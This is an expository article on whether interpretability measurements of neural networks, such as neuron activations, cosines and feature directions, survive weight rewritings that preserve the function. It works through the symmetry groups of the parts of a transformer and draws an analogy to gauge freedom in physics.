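# Whether interpretability claims must be invariant under reparameterizations of a network

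## How a network can be rewritten without changing what it computes

A neural network turns an input into an output through a sequence of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies it by a table of numbers (the weights), usually applies a simple nonlinear function to the result, and passes the new list on. Training adjusts the weights slightly, over a very large number of examples, until the outputs come out right. In a language model, the input is text split into words or pieces of words (tokens), and the output is a probability for every token that could come next. Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which every layer adds its output to a running vector for each token, called the residual stream.

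The lists of numbers a network computes between input and output are its hidden vectors. A list of d numbers can also be treated as an arrow in d-dimensional space, with a length (its norm) and angles to other arrows. In Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open model, d is 4,096. Where a layer applies its nonlinear function to each entry separately, researchers call the entry a neuron and its value the neuron's activation. The last step is usually a linear readout. For each possible output, the network multiplies each entry of the final hidden vector by a fixed weight and adds up the products. Researchers also fit their own linear readouts, called linear probes, to test whether a hidden vector carries enough information to distinguish, for example, French text from English.

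Interpretability is the attempt to explain what a network does by studying its weights and hidden vectors as well as its outputs. An interpretability claim combines a measurement of either with a conclusion about the model drawn from that measurement.

Some such claims concern a single neuron. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) describes neuron 8079 in layer 23 of a language model, which responds to the word "is" in phrases about state capitals. Adjusting that neuron alone flipped the model's top answer from the capital (Austin) to the state (Texas) in a majority of the examples.

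Other interpretability claims concern the angles between vectors. Researchers add a steering vector to a model's hidden vector while the model is writing, to push the text towards a trait such as politeness. In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) derived steering vectors for five traits by two different methods and compared the results by their cosine, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors pointing in opposite directions. The cosines ran from −0.54 to +0.32, so the two methods often gave very different directions for the same trait, such as politeness or sentiment.

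One example of a claim about norms is the finding in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) that the residual stream gets longer from layer to layer. Over five layers, its average length became 8.8 times as large in Llama, 3.7 times as large in Pythia and 3.1 times as large in GPT-J.

Probably the most common kind of claim is that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of hidden vectors, called a feature direction. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea back to word vectors in which "king" minus "queen" came out close to "man" minus "woman". It also describes a direction in Claude 3 Sonnet for the Golden Gate Bridge. When researchers strengthened this direction, the model steered its text towards the bridge. In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026), probes did about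 as well on hidden vectors rescaled to length one as on the originals, but were close to chance when given only the length. The paper concludes that concepts are encoded in the direction of a hidden vector and hardly at all in its norm.

All of these measurements use the coordinates that training happened to produce for the hidden vectors. Those coordinates are partly arbitrary, as even a very small network shows.

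### A worked example

Suppose a network has two possible inputs, (1,0) and (0,1). Its first layer uses the identity matrix as its weights and has no nonlinearity, so the hidden vectors are the same as the inputs. The readout weights are (2,3), so the outputs are 2·1 + 3·0 = 2 and 2·0 + 3·1 = 3.

Now apply the matrix D = [[1,1],[0,1]] to the hidden vectors. D sends any vector (a, b) to (a + b, b), so the first hidden vector stays at (1,0) and the second moves to (1,1). With the old readout the second output would jump to 5, which means the readout has to change as well. D's inverse sends (p, q) to (p − q, q). To recover the old output from a new vector (p, q), undo D and then apply (2,3):

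2(p − q) + 3q = 2p + q.

The new readout is therefore (2,1), and the outputs are 2·1 + 1·0 = 2 and 2·1 + 1·1 = 3, as before.

D can be built into the network's existing weights. Replacing the identity in the first layer with D and using (2,1) as the readout gives an ordinary two-layer network of the same size with different weights. A change of weights that leaves the input-output function the same is called a reparameterization, or function-preserving rewriting. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (Cain, 2026) gives the general recipe, in which hidden vectors h become Dh and the next layer's weights W become WD⁻¹. The output is the same for any h because WD⁻¹Dh = Wh. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) explains that a two-layer linear network of any width has this freedom for every invertible matrix. A nonlinear function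 between the layers removes much of the freedom, and how much remains in a transformer differs from one part of it to another.

Changing a network's weights allows fewer rewrites than changing coordinates in general. The Alignment Forum post *coordinate free interpretability theory* permits any reversible change of coordinates, such as a conversion to polar coordinates, as long as the next layer undoes it. This preserves the outputs, but an ordinary layer cannot absorb a conversion to polar coordinates into its weights, so the conversion is not a reparameterization in the sense used here.

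D leaves the outputs unchanged. The two hidden vectors are still linearly independent (neither is a multiple of the other), and their span, the set of vectors one can reach by scaling and adding them, still has dimension 2. But the angle between them has changed from 90 degrees (cosine 0) to 45 degrees (cosine 0.71), and the second vector's length has grown from 1 to 1.41. The first entry of the hidden vector, which was active only on the first input, is now equally active on both. The claim that "this network keeps its two inputs at right angles" is therefore true for the original weights but false for the new ones, although the two networks give the same output for every input.

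The same thing happens in trained networks. Cain took a small network that classifies handwritten digits and applied an invertible matrix to its hidden vectors and the inverse to its final layer. The predictions were identical, and the scores differed by at most about 0.000015, but the cosine between pairs of hidden vectors changed by 0.13 on average. Cain also compared each input's ten nearest neighbours before and after the change. The neighbours on both lists made up 72% of those on either list, which means a little over eight in ten were kept.

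At a linear readout, fixing the outputs mostly rules out any more freedom than this. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, prove that if two networks with hidden vectors of the same size give the same scores on every input, then exactly one invertible matrix maps one network's hidden vectors to the other's. The theorem requires that the hidden vectors span the whole space and that the readout have as many linearly independent rows as the hidden vectors have dimensions.

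The toy network doesn't meet that condition because it has one output and two hidden dimensions. Hidden vectors (1,0) and (1.5,0) with readout (2,0) also give the outputs 2 and 3, but these vectors lie on one line. So the outputs alone don't guarantee linear independence. The rewrite by D preserved it because D is invertible. A language model is more likely to meet the condition because it scores tens of thousands of possible tokens and has only a few thousand hidden dimensions.

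### Groups, invariants and inner products

Applying D twice, applying its inverse, or applying the identity transformation, which changes nothing, would also have worked, each with a matching readout. A set of transformations is a group if it contains the identity, the inverse of each member, and the result of applying any two members in turn.

For the toy network, the largest group of linear rewritings is the general linear group GL(2), which consists of all invertible 2×2 matrices. In d dimensions it is GL(d). The matrices must be invertible. For example, the non-invertible matrix that sends (a, b) to (a + b, 0) would send both hidden vectors to (1, 0), and no readout could then return 2 for one and 3 for the other.

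The orthogonal group O(d) is a subgroup of GL(d) containing only the rotations and reflections, which are the matrices R for which RᵀR is the identity (Rᵀ, the transpose, is R with rows and columns exchanged). The permutations, which only reorder the entries of a vector, form a smaller group within O(d). Permuting a layer's neurons, along with the weights into and out of them, only renumbers the neurons.

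The toy network, with the readout adjusted each time, comes out as follows.

| | Original | After D, from GL(2) | After a 45° rotation, from O(2) | After swapping the entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden vectors | (1,0), (0,1) | (1,0), (1,1) | (0.71,0.71), (−0.71,0.71) | (0,1), (1,0) |
| Readout | (2,3) | (2,1) | (−0.71,3.54) | (3,2) |
| Outputs | 2, 3 | 2, 3 | 2, 3 | 2, 3 |
| Dimension of the span | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
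| Cosine | 0 | 0.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Length of second vector | 1 | 1.41 | 1 | 1 |
| First entry on each input | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 0.71, −0.71 | 0, 1 |

A quantity is invariant under a group when no member of the group changes it. The dimension of the span is invariant under GL(2), while the cosine is invariant under O(2) but not under GL(2). A claim of invariance therefore needs to name the group, and a larger group leaves fewer invariants. *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* (Karasan, 2026) includes the group in its definition, calling a statistic invariant if it has the same value under every rewriting that the given architecture permits.

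The bottom row of the table differs from the rest. After the swap, the entry that is active only on the first input moves from first place to second. After the rotation, no entry is active only on the first input. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026) makes the corresponding point about methods that list important neurons by number. Permuting a layer's neurons changes the list, but the permitted rewritings of the residual stream leave those neurons' activations unchanged.

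A list of neuron numbers that changes in step with the renumbering is equivariant rather than invariant. This means that transforming the network and then running the procedure that produces the list gives the same answer as running the procedure and then transforming its result. Subtracting one hidden vector from another, for example, is equivariant under GL(2). In the original network, the second hidden vector minus the first is (−1,1), and D sends that to (0,1). In the rewritten network, the subtraction gives (1,1) − (1,0), which is also (0,1).

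If we rescale each hidden vector to length one before subtracting, the original network still gives (−1,1), but the rewritten network gives (−0.29,0.71), which isn't parallel to (0,1). In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) ask that the procedure for extracting a vector or subspace be equivariant and that the final claim about it be invariant.

Lengths and angles come from an inner product, a rule that takes two vectors and returns a number. The dot product is the most familiar one, but any rule of the form uᵀGv works if G is a symmetric matrix that gives every nonzero vector a positive length. Cain points out that applying D and then using the dot product gives the same lengths and angles as leaving the vectors unchanged and using G = DᵀD. Here G is [[1,1],[1,2]], and under it the original vectors (1,0) and (0,1) have lengths 1 and 1.41 and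 a cosine of 0.71.

A language model's final layer can also be rewritten without changing its output. The model scores each candidate token by taking the dot product of the last hidden vector with a vector for that token, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) observe that the token vectors can be multiplied by any invertible matrix A without changing any probability, as long as the hidden vectors are changed to compensate. The training objective depends on the vectors only through those probabilities, so it does not determine which inner product should define lengths and angles. Park, Choe and Veitch therefore chose an inner product under which concepts that can vary independently, such as English versus French and male versus female, are at right angles.

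### Vectors to add and vectors to read with

The hidden vectors in the example changed by D, but the readout changed by a different transformation. This difference is easy to miss because each hidden vector is a list of two numbers, and so is the readout.

Adding the steering vector (0,1) to the first hidden vector gives (1,1), which raises the original readout from 2 to 5. In the rewritten network, the steering vector must become D(0,1) = (1,1). Adding it to (1,0) gives (2,1), and the new readout (2,1) returns 2·2 + 1·1 = 5. If the steering vector had stayed at (0,1), the output would have risen only to 3. A steering vector is a difference between two hidden vectors, so it must be transformed in the same way they are. Venkatesh and Kurapath write out the same calculation for a layer followed by a nonlinear function. As they note, it requires new weights in the next layer, so it can't be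 carried out on a frozen model by choosing a different steering vector.

A readout must return the same score as before from hidden vectors that have changed. If the hidden vector h becomes Dh, the readout w must become D⁻ᵀw, where D⁻ᵀ is the inverse of D, transposed, so that its dot product with Dh equals the old w·h. In the example, D⁻ᵀ is [[1,0],[−1,1]], which sends (a, b) to (a, b − a), so (2,3) becomes (2,1), the readout found earlier. Applying D itself to the readout would have produced (5,3) and outputs of 5 and 8.

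Researchers sometimes fit a probe and then use its weights as a steering vector, which treats a readout as if it were a direction in the hidden space. In the toy example, the original network's readout is (2,3), and adding that to a hidden vector raises the output by 2·2 + 3·3 = 13. The rewritten network's readout is (2,1), and adding that raises the output by only 2·2 + 1·1 = 5. What looks like the same experiment therefore has different effects on two networks that agree on every input.

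Rotations and reflections don't cause this problem, because the inverse transpose of such a matrix R is R itself, so readouts and displacements change in the same way. There is no general fix for all of GL(d). Yao and colleagues prove that, in two or more dimensions, the only rule for converting readouts into displacements that is equivariant under every invertible matrix sends every readout to zero. An inner product supplies a conversion, but the choice of inner product then becomes part of the claim.

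### The question

Nobody disputes this algebra, but researchers disagree on whether a claim about a network's internals must hold under every rewriting that preserves the network's function, or whether it may rely on the coordinates of the trained weights.

The two opposed answers are called "purist" and "pragmatist" here, though the authors don't use these names for themselves. To the purist, as Yao and colleagues put it, a quantity that changes while the function stays fixed belongs to the parameterization and not to the model. Purists therefore hold that only invariant quantities can support a claim about the model, and that anything else needs a stated choice of coordinates or inner product.

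Pragmatists hold that a trained network's coordinates are not arbitrary, because its nonlinear functions act on particular axes and training took place in those axes. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) suggest in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* that this may justify studying individual neurons in some networks. On the pragmatist view, researchers may take measurements in those coordinates at face value, even if other weights would compute the same function but give different measurements.

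## Which rewritings a transformer allows at each place

The toy network could absorb any invertible matrix because it had no nonlinear step between its two layers. A transformer has a normalization step before each block, a softmax inside attention and a nonlinear function at every neuron, and each rules out a different set of matrices. The symmetry group therefore depends on the reading point, the place in the network where a researcher reads the hidden vector.

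### The residual stream

Each transformer layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP block, which contains the neurons. A block reads from the residual stream by multiplying the stream's vector by weight matrices, and writes to the stream by adding its output. The first vector written to the stream comes from the embedding table, which holds one vector per token. After the last block, the readout reads from the stream to score the possible next tokens.

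Most current models normalize the vector before each read. Llama and Qwen models use RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries (its length divided by √d) and then multiplies each entry by a learned number called a gain. The gains stretch the vector along its coordinate axes, which would interfere with a rotation. But a weight matrix always follows the gains, and they can be folded into it by multiplying each of its columns by the matching gain and setting the gains to 1, which leaves the network's function unchanged. *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (Shirodkar, 2026) lists this trade between gains and weights as a separate symmetry. The trade doesn't change the stream, but it makes the scale of every coordinate arbitrary in a vector taken just after the gains.

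Without gains, the normalizer only divides by length. If Q is a rotation or reflection, Qx is as long as x, so normalizing Qx gives Q times the normalized x. Suppose we multiply every matrix that writes to the stream by Q on the left (output biases too), and every matrix that reads from it by Qᵀ on the right. A read that computed W times the normalized vector now computes WQᵀQ times it, which is equal because QᵀQ is the identity. Every query, neuron and output score keeps its value, while each stream vector x becomes Qx. In *SliceGPT*, Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) prove this for every orthogonal matrix and use it to compress models. They rotate the stream so that its directions of greatest variance come first, then delete the last coordinates. On Llama-2 70B they removed up to 25% of the parameters and kept 99% of the performance on test tasks.

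The same Q must apply at every layer, because the stream at layer 20 is the sum of everything written before it. *Transformer models are gauge invariant* (2024) gives each layer its own rotation, but only by inserting an extra rotation into the connections that carry the stream past each block, which changes the architecture. In a standard transformer, Q therefore also preserves the cosine between a vector at layer 5 and one at layer 20.

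Experiments on trained models confirm the algebra. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) applied a random rotation to a 200-million-parameter model. The test loss, about 3.02, changed much less than it does between training runs with different random seeds. Karasan applied 25 such transformations across five small models. None of them changed the tokens the models produced, and the log-probabilities of fixed answers changed by less than 0.0001.

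The one exception is models that use a single matrix as both the embedding table and the readout. In these models, the final gains can't be folded into the readout without also changing the embedding table. If the gains all differ in size, the only rewritings left are reorderings and sign flips of the coordinates. Allowing the full set of rotations requires storing the two matrices separately.

The group also contains a change of scale. In a model that normalizes before each block, we can multiply the embeddings and every block's output weights and biases by the same positive number c. Each stream vector x becomes cx, the normalizer divides by a length that is also multiplied by c, and every component that reads the stream gets almost exactly the same input as before. The small difference arises because implementations add a small constant ε to the mean square to avoid dividing by zero. For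 a vector with mean square m, the original normalizer gives x/√(m + ε) and the rescaled network gives x/√(m + ε/c²). With m = 1, ε = 0.00001 and c = 2, the two differ by about four parts in a million. Changing ε to c²ε in the rescaled network removes the difference.

So the rewritings of the stream include every map cQ. All of these maps preserve cosines. They can change absolute norms, but they preserve ratios of norms because the same c applies everywhere.

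This group is much smaller than researchers sometimes say. Elhage and colleagues write that one could transform the stream by an "arbitrary full-rank linear transformation" and compensate in the other matrices, but this is true only without normalization. For example, doubling the first coordinate of a two-dimensional stream turns the vectors (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1) into (2,0), (0,1) and (2,1). Scaled to length one, the original vectors are (1,0), (0,1) and (0.71,0.71), and the transformed ones are (1,0), (0,1) and (0.89,0.45). The only matrix that restores the first two is the identity, which doesn't restore the third.

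If a matrix A acts on the stream, the compensated read returns the old result multiplied by |x|/|Ax|. A fixed matrix can correct for this factor only if the factor is the same for every x, so A must be a rotation or reflection times a constant. This assumes that the stream vectors fill the space and that the reading matrices together respond to every direction. Any direction that no block responds to is unconstrained. *DOTResize* (2025), another compression method, has the same constraint. It factors a general invertible matrix into an orthogonal and a triangular part, passes only the orthogonal part through the normalizer, and merges the triangular part into another matrix.

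GPT-2 and Pythia use LayerNorm instead of RMSNorm. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the entries before dividing. As *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out, this singles out the all-ones vector (1, 1, …, 1), because subtracting the mean removes a vector's component along that direction. If a rotation tilted the all-ones vector, LayerNorm would remove a different component. The permitted rotations and reflections therefore either fix the all-ones vector or send it to its negative. Karasan uses those that fix it for Pythia-1B. The restriction is slight, since the rotations of a 4,096-dimensional space have 8,386,560 degrees of freedom and those that fix one vector have 8,382,465.

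LayerNorm's mean subtraction also allows rewritings that are not available in RMSNorm models. No block receives the component along the all-ones vector, so a rewriting can change that component freely. For example, the embeddings (1,−1,0,0) and (0,0,1,−1) are at right angles. Adding 10 to every entry of both raises their cosine from 0 to 0.995, but LayerNorm subtracts the 10, so the outputs stay the same. Such rewritings leave cosines in a LayerNorm model's residual stream unchanged only if the researcher subtracts the mean first.

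A LayerNorm model can also be converted into an RMSNorm model. Ashkboos and colleagues build the mean subtraction into the matrices that write to the stream, after which plain RMSNorm gives the same result and any rotation of the stream is allowed. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) uses the same conversion and adds that the rotation can map the stream into more dimensions without changing the function. But the conversion and the increase in dimensions both change the architecture as well as the weights, so they fall outside the definition of a reparameterization used here.

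### Attention heads

An attention block contains several heads. For each token, a head multiplies the normalized stream vector by three matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key gives a score, and a softmax turns the scores into weights. The head then takes the weighted sum of the values, multiplies it by an output matrix, and writes the result to the stream. In Llama-3.1-8B, each query, key and value has 128 dimensions (d_head), while the stream has 4,096.

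Queries and keys affect the output only through their dot products. For any invertible matrix Λ, replacing every query q with Λq and every key k with Λ⁻ᵀk leaves those dot products unchanged. Suppose q = (1,2) and k = (3,1), so their dot product is 5. Doubling the first entry of q and halving that of k gives (2,2) and (1.5,1), whose dot product is also 5. But the key's length falls from 3.16 to 1.80, and its cosine with the query rises from 0.71 to 0.98.

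We can also multiply a head's values by any invertible matrix Λ, independently of any change to its queries and keys. This multiplies the weighted sum of the values by Λ, which the output matrix can cancel by absorbing Λ⁻¹. Each head therefore has one copy of GL(d_head) acting on its queries and keys and another acting on its values. Reordering the heads, along with their weights, also leaves the layer's output unchanged.

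For plain attention, *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* (2024) characterized this group of rewritings as the largest possible. According to *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026), two attention blocks that compute the same function are related by a member of the group if all their matrices have full rank d_head and no two heads in the same block have the same product of query and key matrices. Almost all weights meet these conditions. The theorem leaves out bias terms, which allow a few more rewritings. For example, adding a constant vector to every key shifts all of one query's scores by the same amount, and the softmax cancels the shift.

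Yao and colleagues show that no inner product on the keys is invariant under GL(d_head), because multiplying all keys by c multiplies any inner product between two of them by c². The same rewriting does not change the residual stream, so it is no objection to a cosine measured there.

Splitting attention into heads removes a lot of freedom. A single head as wide as Llama's stream would allow about 16.8 million degrees of freedom in its queries and keys, while 32 heads of 128 dimensions allow about 0.5 million. *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) argues that using several heads has this effect, and that sharing keys among query heads has a similar one. In Llama-3.1-8B, four query heads share each key and value, so all four must use the same Λ, which leaves eight independent choices per block instead of 32.

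Most recent language models use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which reduces the group for queries and keys much further. RoPE divides the coordinates of each query and key into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, at a different rate for each pair. The score between two tokens a distance τ apart is then qᵀR(τ)k, where R(τ) applies the rotations for distance τ to all the pairs.

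Suppose queries become Λq and keys become Λ′k. The scores stay the same if ΛᵀR(τ)Λ′ = R(τ) at every distance. At distance zero R is the identity, so Λ′ must be Λ⁻ᵀ as before. Putting that back in gives R(τ)Λ′ = Λ′R(τ), so Λ′ has to commute with the rotation at every distance. A matrix that mixed two pairs couldn't do this, because the pairs turn at different speeds. Within one pair, the only matrices that commute with rotations of the plane have the form

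[[a, −b], [b, a]],

which is a rotation combined with a stretch by √(a² + b²). RoPE thus leaves one angle and one positive scale for each coordinate pair, with the queries getting the reciprocal scale. For a head of 128 dimensions that is 128 degrees of freedom, down from 16,384. Tran and colleagues prove that, for almost all weights, nothing else remains apart from swapping heads. Bento and Seabra (2026), in *Gauge Quant*, find only the 64 angles, because they consider orthogonal maps alone.

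The scales alone can change the angles between keys. For example, the keys (1,0,1,0) and (1,0,−1,0) are at right angles, but doubling the first pair of coordinates in both raises their cosine to 0.6. RoPE doesn't act on the values, so any invertible linear map in GL(d_head) is still allowed there. If a model applies RoPE to only some of the query and key coordinates, any invertible linear map is also allowed among the rest.

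Some newer models also normalize each query and key before the rotary step. Without gains, this fixes every key's length, so a rewriting can rotate each pair of coordinates but not rescale it, and cosines between normalized keys don't change. Learned gains make rescaling possible again, because doubling a pair's key gains and halving its query gains changes no score. But with gains, a pair can turn only in steps of 90 degrees unless its two key gains are equal and its two query gains are equal.

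### Neurons

An MLP block multiplies the normalized stream vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function σ to each entry and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Inserting a matrix A before σ is harmless only if some matrix B has the same effect after σ, so that σ(Az) = Bσ(z) for every z. Godfrey and colleagues work out which matrices A meet this condition for several choices of σ.

The neurons can always be reordered. With ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero, each neuron's input can also be multiplied by a positive number, because ReLU(2z) = 2·ReLU(z). ReLU does not allow any other rewritings, such as rotations. Godfrey and colleagues tested this on a small image classifier by transforming one layer, freezing the network up to that point and retraining the rest. A random rotation reduced accuracy much more than a random reordering and rescaling did.

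GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU used in GPT-2 and many other language models, doesn't allow rescaling either. Doubling the input from 1 to 2 multiplies the output by 2.3, but doubling it from −1 to −2 multiplies the output by 0.29, so no constant factor can correct for both. Only reorderings are left, so GELU neurons have the smallest group of any reading point in a transformer, and their activations have a fixed scale and sign.

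Llama and many other recent models use gated neurons (SwiGLU), which allow more rewritings. Each one multiplies a gate, which is a smooth nonlinear function of the block's input, by a factor that is linear in that input. The gate can't be rescaled, just as a GELU neuron can't, but you can multiply the linear factor by any nonzero number if you divide the neuron's output weights by the same number. For example, a neuron with gate 0.73 and linear factor 2 has activation 1.46. Multiplying its linear weights by −3 and dividing its output weights by −3 changes the activation to −4.38 but leaves the block's output the same. So even the sign of a gated neuron's activation is a convention.

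Some settings of the weights can have further symmetries. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a ReLU neuron that is off for every input. Many different weights keep it off, and not all of them are rescalings of one another. For ReLU networks with two layers, they report a proof that reordering and rescaling are the only symmetries unless two neurons switch on and off along the same boundary. Deeper ReLU networks can have hidden symmetries, which become more common with depth and rarer with width.

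### Rotated models in use

Engineers routinely apply some of these rewritings when they quantize a model, which means storing each of its numbers in a few bits, for example four, to save memory. One very large entry forces all the others to be rounded more coarsely, and a rotation reduces this problem by spreading that entry over many coordinates. *QuaRot* (2024) moves the normalizer's gains into the neighbouring weights and then rotates the residual stream, as above. It uses fixed random rotations, while the later method SpinQuant learns rotations that suit the quantized model.

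The same methods show where the symmetry stops. Bento and Seabra build a rotation of each head's values entirely into the weights, but their rotation of the SwiGLU neurons has to stay in the network as an extra multiplication, because the weights before the nonlinearity can't absorb it. Rounding the weights also breaks the symmetry, so two models that are equivalent at full precision can differ a good deal afterward. Bento and Seabra's rotated Llama-2 7B and an identically trained copy without rotations both had a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 4.08 with unrounded weights, but with four-bit weights the rotated model scored 5.45 and the other 13.22.

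### The final layer

All the groups so far come from changing the weights of one model. Lee and Kondor's theorem relates two models, which may differ in depth, training and everything else before the final layer. Let h(x) and h\*(x) be their final hidden vectors, and W and W\* their readout matrices. Suppose that Wh(x) = W\*h\*(x) for every input x, that the vectors h(x) span all d dimensions, and that both readouts have rank d. Then there is exactly one invertible matrix B such that h\*(x) = Bh(x) for every x.

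Because W\* has rank d, some matrix L makes LW\* the identity. Multiplying both sides of the equality by L gives h\*(x) = LWh(x), so B is LW. Substituting this back gives W\*Bh(x) = Wh(x) for every x, and since the h(x) span the space, W\*B = W. W has rank d, so B must also have rank d and is therefore invertible.

If the models agree only on the probabilities, their token vectors may also differ by one shared vector, which changes all the scores for an input by the same amount. If the readouts have biases, B may come with a constant shift. As Karasan notes, Roeder and colleagues had already concluded in 2021 that learned representations may be determined only up to an invertible linear map.

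Real models' outputs agree only approximately. Lee and Kondor show that a linear map then approximately relates the models' hidden vectors. The error can be large, and it depends on how strongly the readout responds to the directions that affect it least. Karasan cites work by Nielsen and colleagues (2025) in which models with nearly identical output distributions need not have similar representations.

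The theorem shows that if two models agree, some invertible matrix connects them, but it doesn't imply that every invertible matrix turns a given model into another with the same architecture. Every invertible matrix did so in the toy network, but a transformer usually has a final normalizer just before the readout, which rules out most matrices.

Suppose both models end in RMSNorm, with the gains folded into their readouts. Then every h(x) and h\*(x) has length √d, so B preserves the length of each h(x). Each input x therefore gives one equation, h(x)ᵀ(BᵀB − I)h(x) = 0, where I is the identity. The symmetric matrix BᵀB − I has d(d+1)/2 unknown entries, about 8.4 million for d = 4,096. With at least that many independent equations, which a modest amount of text should supply, all the entries must be zero. B is then orthogonal, so it preserves the angles between the final hidden vectors as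 well as their lengths.

This narrows the freedom that Park, Choe and Veitch pointed out, in which any invertible matrix could act on the token vectors. That freedom exists for the softmax readout alone, but changing the weights before the normalizer can't produce most of those matrices. If the gains stay where they are, the model can also stretch its final vectors along the coordinate axes, and the reachable matrices then have a little over half the degrees of freedom of GL(d). *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) likewise starts its argument about what can't be recovered from outputs with general invertible matrices, restricts them to orthogonal ones for models with normalization layers, and restricts them again for LayerNorm. LayerNorm's centered vectors are all perpendicular to the all-ones vector, so they span only d − 1 dimensions, and Lee and Kondor's theorem must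 be applied within that smaller space.

Suppose two different models give equal scores. Their residual-stream vectors just before the final normalization layer must point in the same direction, up to a shared rotation, but their lengths can differ by a factor that varies from input to input. By contrast, rewriting a single model changes all the lengths by the same factor.

The table gives the group at each reading point for typical weights. "Angles" and "norms" refer to vectors taken at the same reading point.

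| Reading point | Permitted rewritings | Do angles survive? | Do norms survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, RMSNorm | O(d) and one positive scale | Yes | Only their ratios |
| Residual stream, LayerNorm | Orthogonal maps that fix the all-ones vector, one positive scale, any change along the all-ones vector | Only after subtracting the mean | Only their ratios, after subtracting the mean |
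| Queries and keys, no RoPE | GL(d_head) | No | No |
| Queries and keys, RoPE | One rotation and one positive scale per coordinate pair | No | No |
| Queries and keys, RoPE and normalization without gains | One rotation per coordinate pair | Yes | Yes |
| Values | GL(d_head) | No | No |
| ReLU neurons | Reordering, a positive scale per neuron | No | No |
| GELU neurons | Reordering | Yes | Yes |
| SwiGLU neurons | Reordering, a nonzero scale per neuron | No | No |
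| Final hidden vector after RMSNorm, gains moved to the readout | O(d) | Yes | Yes |

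## The case that only invariant quantities describe the model

Angles between keys change under rewritings that leave a transformer's outputs alone, and so does the sign of a SwiGLU neuron. Purists conclude that such quantities do not describe the model. Their argument applies to any statistic S that a researcher computes from a network's weights or hidden vectors:

1. Two settings of the weights, θ and θ′, compute the same function.
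2. S has one value for θ and another for θ′.
3. A property of a function does not depend on which weights compute the function.
4. Therefore S is not a property of the function that θ and θ′ compute.

Rewriting the toy network with D changed the cosine between its hidden vectors but not its outputs, so the cosine is not a property of the function the network computes.

The conclusion that S is not a property of the model needs a further premise, that a model is nothing more than the function it computes. Yao and colleagues draw this conclusion about the model in their introduction, but the proposition they prove concerns only "the model function". A pragmatist can accept all four lines and reply that a model is also a particular set of stored weights, which has properties of its own.

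A quantity can be useful without being invariant. For example, rotation changes the size of a network's largest entries, but that size helps to predict how much accuracy the network loses when engineers quantize it.

The argument also excludes more than purists usually intend, because it doesn't require an invertible matrix to connect θ and θ′. The toy network's outputs can also come from hidden vectors that lie on one line instead of spanning a plane. By the same four-line argument, the dimension of the span isn't a property of the function either, even though it is invariant under GL(2). Purists who want to keep any facts about a network's interior therefore have to compare θ only with the settings that a stated group produces from it. An invariant is then a fact about that family of settings, which may not include every network that computes the function.

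### Gauge freedom in physics

Physicists have long reasoned this way, and Cain borrows their term "gauge" for the choice of hidden coordinates. In electromagnetism, the standard example, the electric potential assigns an energy per unit of charge to each point, but the force on a charge depends only on how the potential changes from place to place. Two metal plates one centimetre apart produce the same field between them, 10,000 volts per metre, whether they are at 0 and 100 volts or at 1,000 and 1,100 volts.

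In an experiment by Michael Faraday, charging a closed metal vessel raised the electric potential of everything inside it but had no physical effect on the contents. James Clerk Maxwell concluded from this that there was no reason to regard the potential "as denoting a physical state" (*Gauge Theories in Physics*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2025).

Magnetism also has a potential, a vector at each point, which can be chosen with much more freedom. The component of the magnetic field along the z axis is ∂A_y/∂x − ∂A_x/∂y, where A is the vector potential. A uniform field of strength B along z can come from A = (0, Bx, 0), which gives B − 0, or from A = (−By, 0, 0), which gives 0 − (−B). With B = 1, the two potentials at the point x = 1, y = 1 are (0, 1, 0) and (−1, 0, 0), which are at right angles. They differ by the gradient of the function Bxy. Adding the gradient of any function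 of position leaves the magnetic field unchanged, because the mixed derivatives cancel. Giulini (2026) explains in *The Meaning and Facets of Symmetry in Physics* that each electromagnetic field corresponds to a set of potentials, and that gauge transformations connect any two members of the set.

Physicists count only gauge-invariant quantities as observable partly because no measurement of the field can single out one potential in the set. *Why Gauge?* (Rovelli, 2013) summarizes another reason, given by Paul Dirac. The equations of motion only partly determine the future of a gauge-dependent quantity, even when the present state is fully known. If nature is deterministic, as classical physics assumes, such a quantity can't be physical.

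Berghofer and François (2024), in *Dressing vs. Fixing*, describe the view that only gauge-invariant quantities can be physically real as nearly universal. They treat the claim that gauge symmetry is only redundancy in the description as separate and more contested. On this question, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts philosophers into three camps. Some hold that the gauge potential describes a real feature of the world, some that it belongs to the theory but is unnecessary, and some that it was never part of the theory's content, any more than the choice of letters for the variables. If the potential is real, nobody can find its value, but if it is unnecessary, it is odd that the best theories of the fundamental forces all use one. According to *Gauge Symmetries, Symmetry Breaking, and Gauge-Invariant Approaches* (2021), the philosopher Michael Redhead called this tension "the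 most pressing problem in current philosophy of physics".

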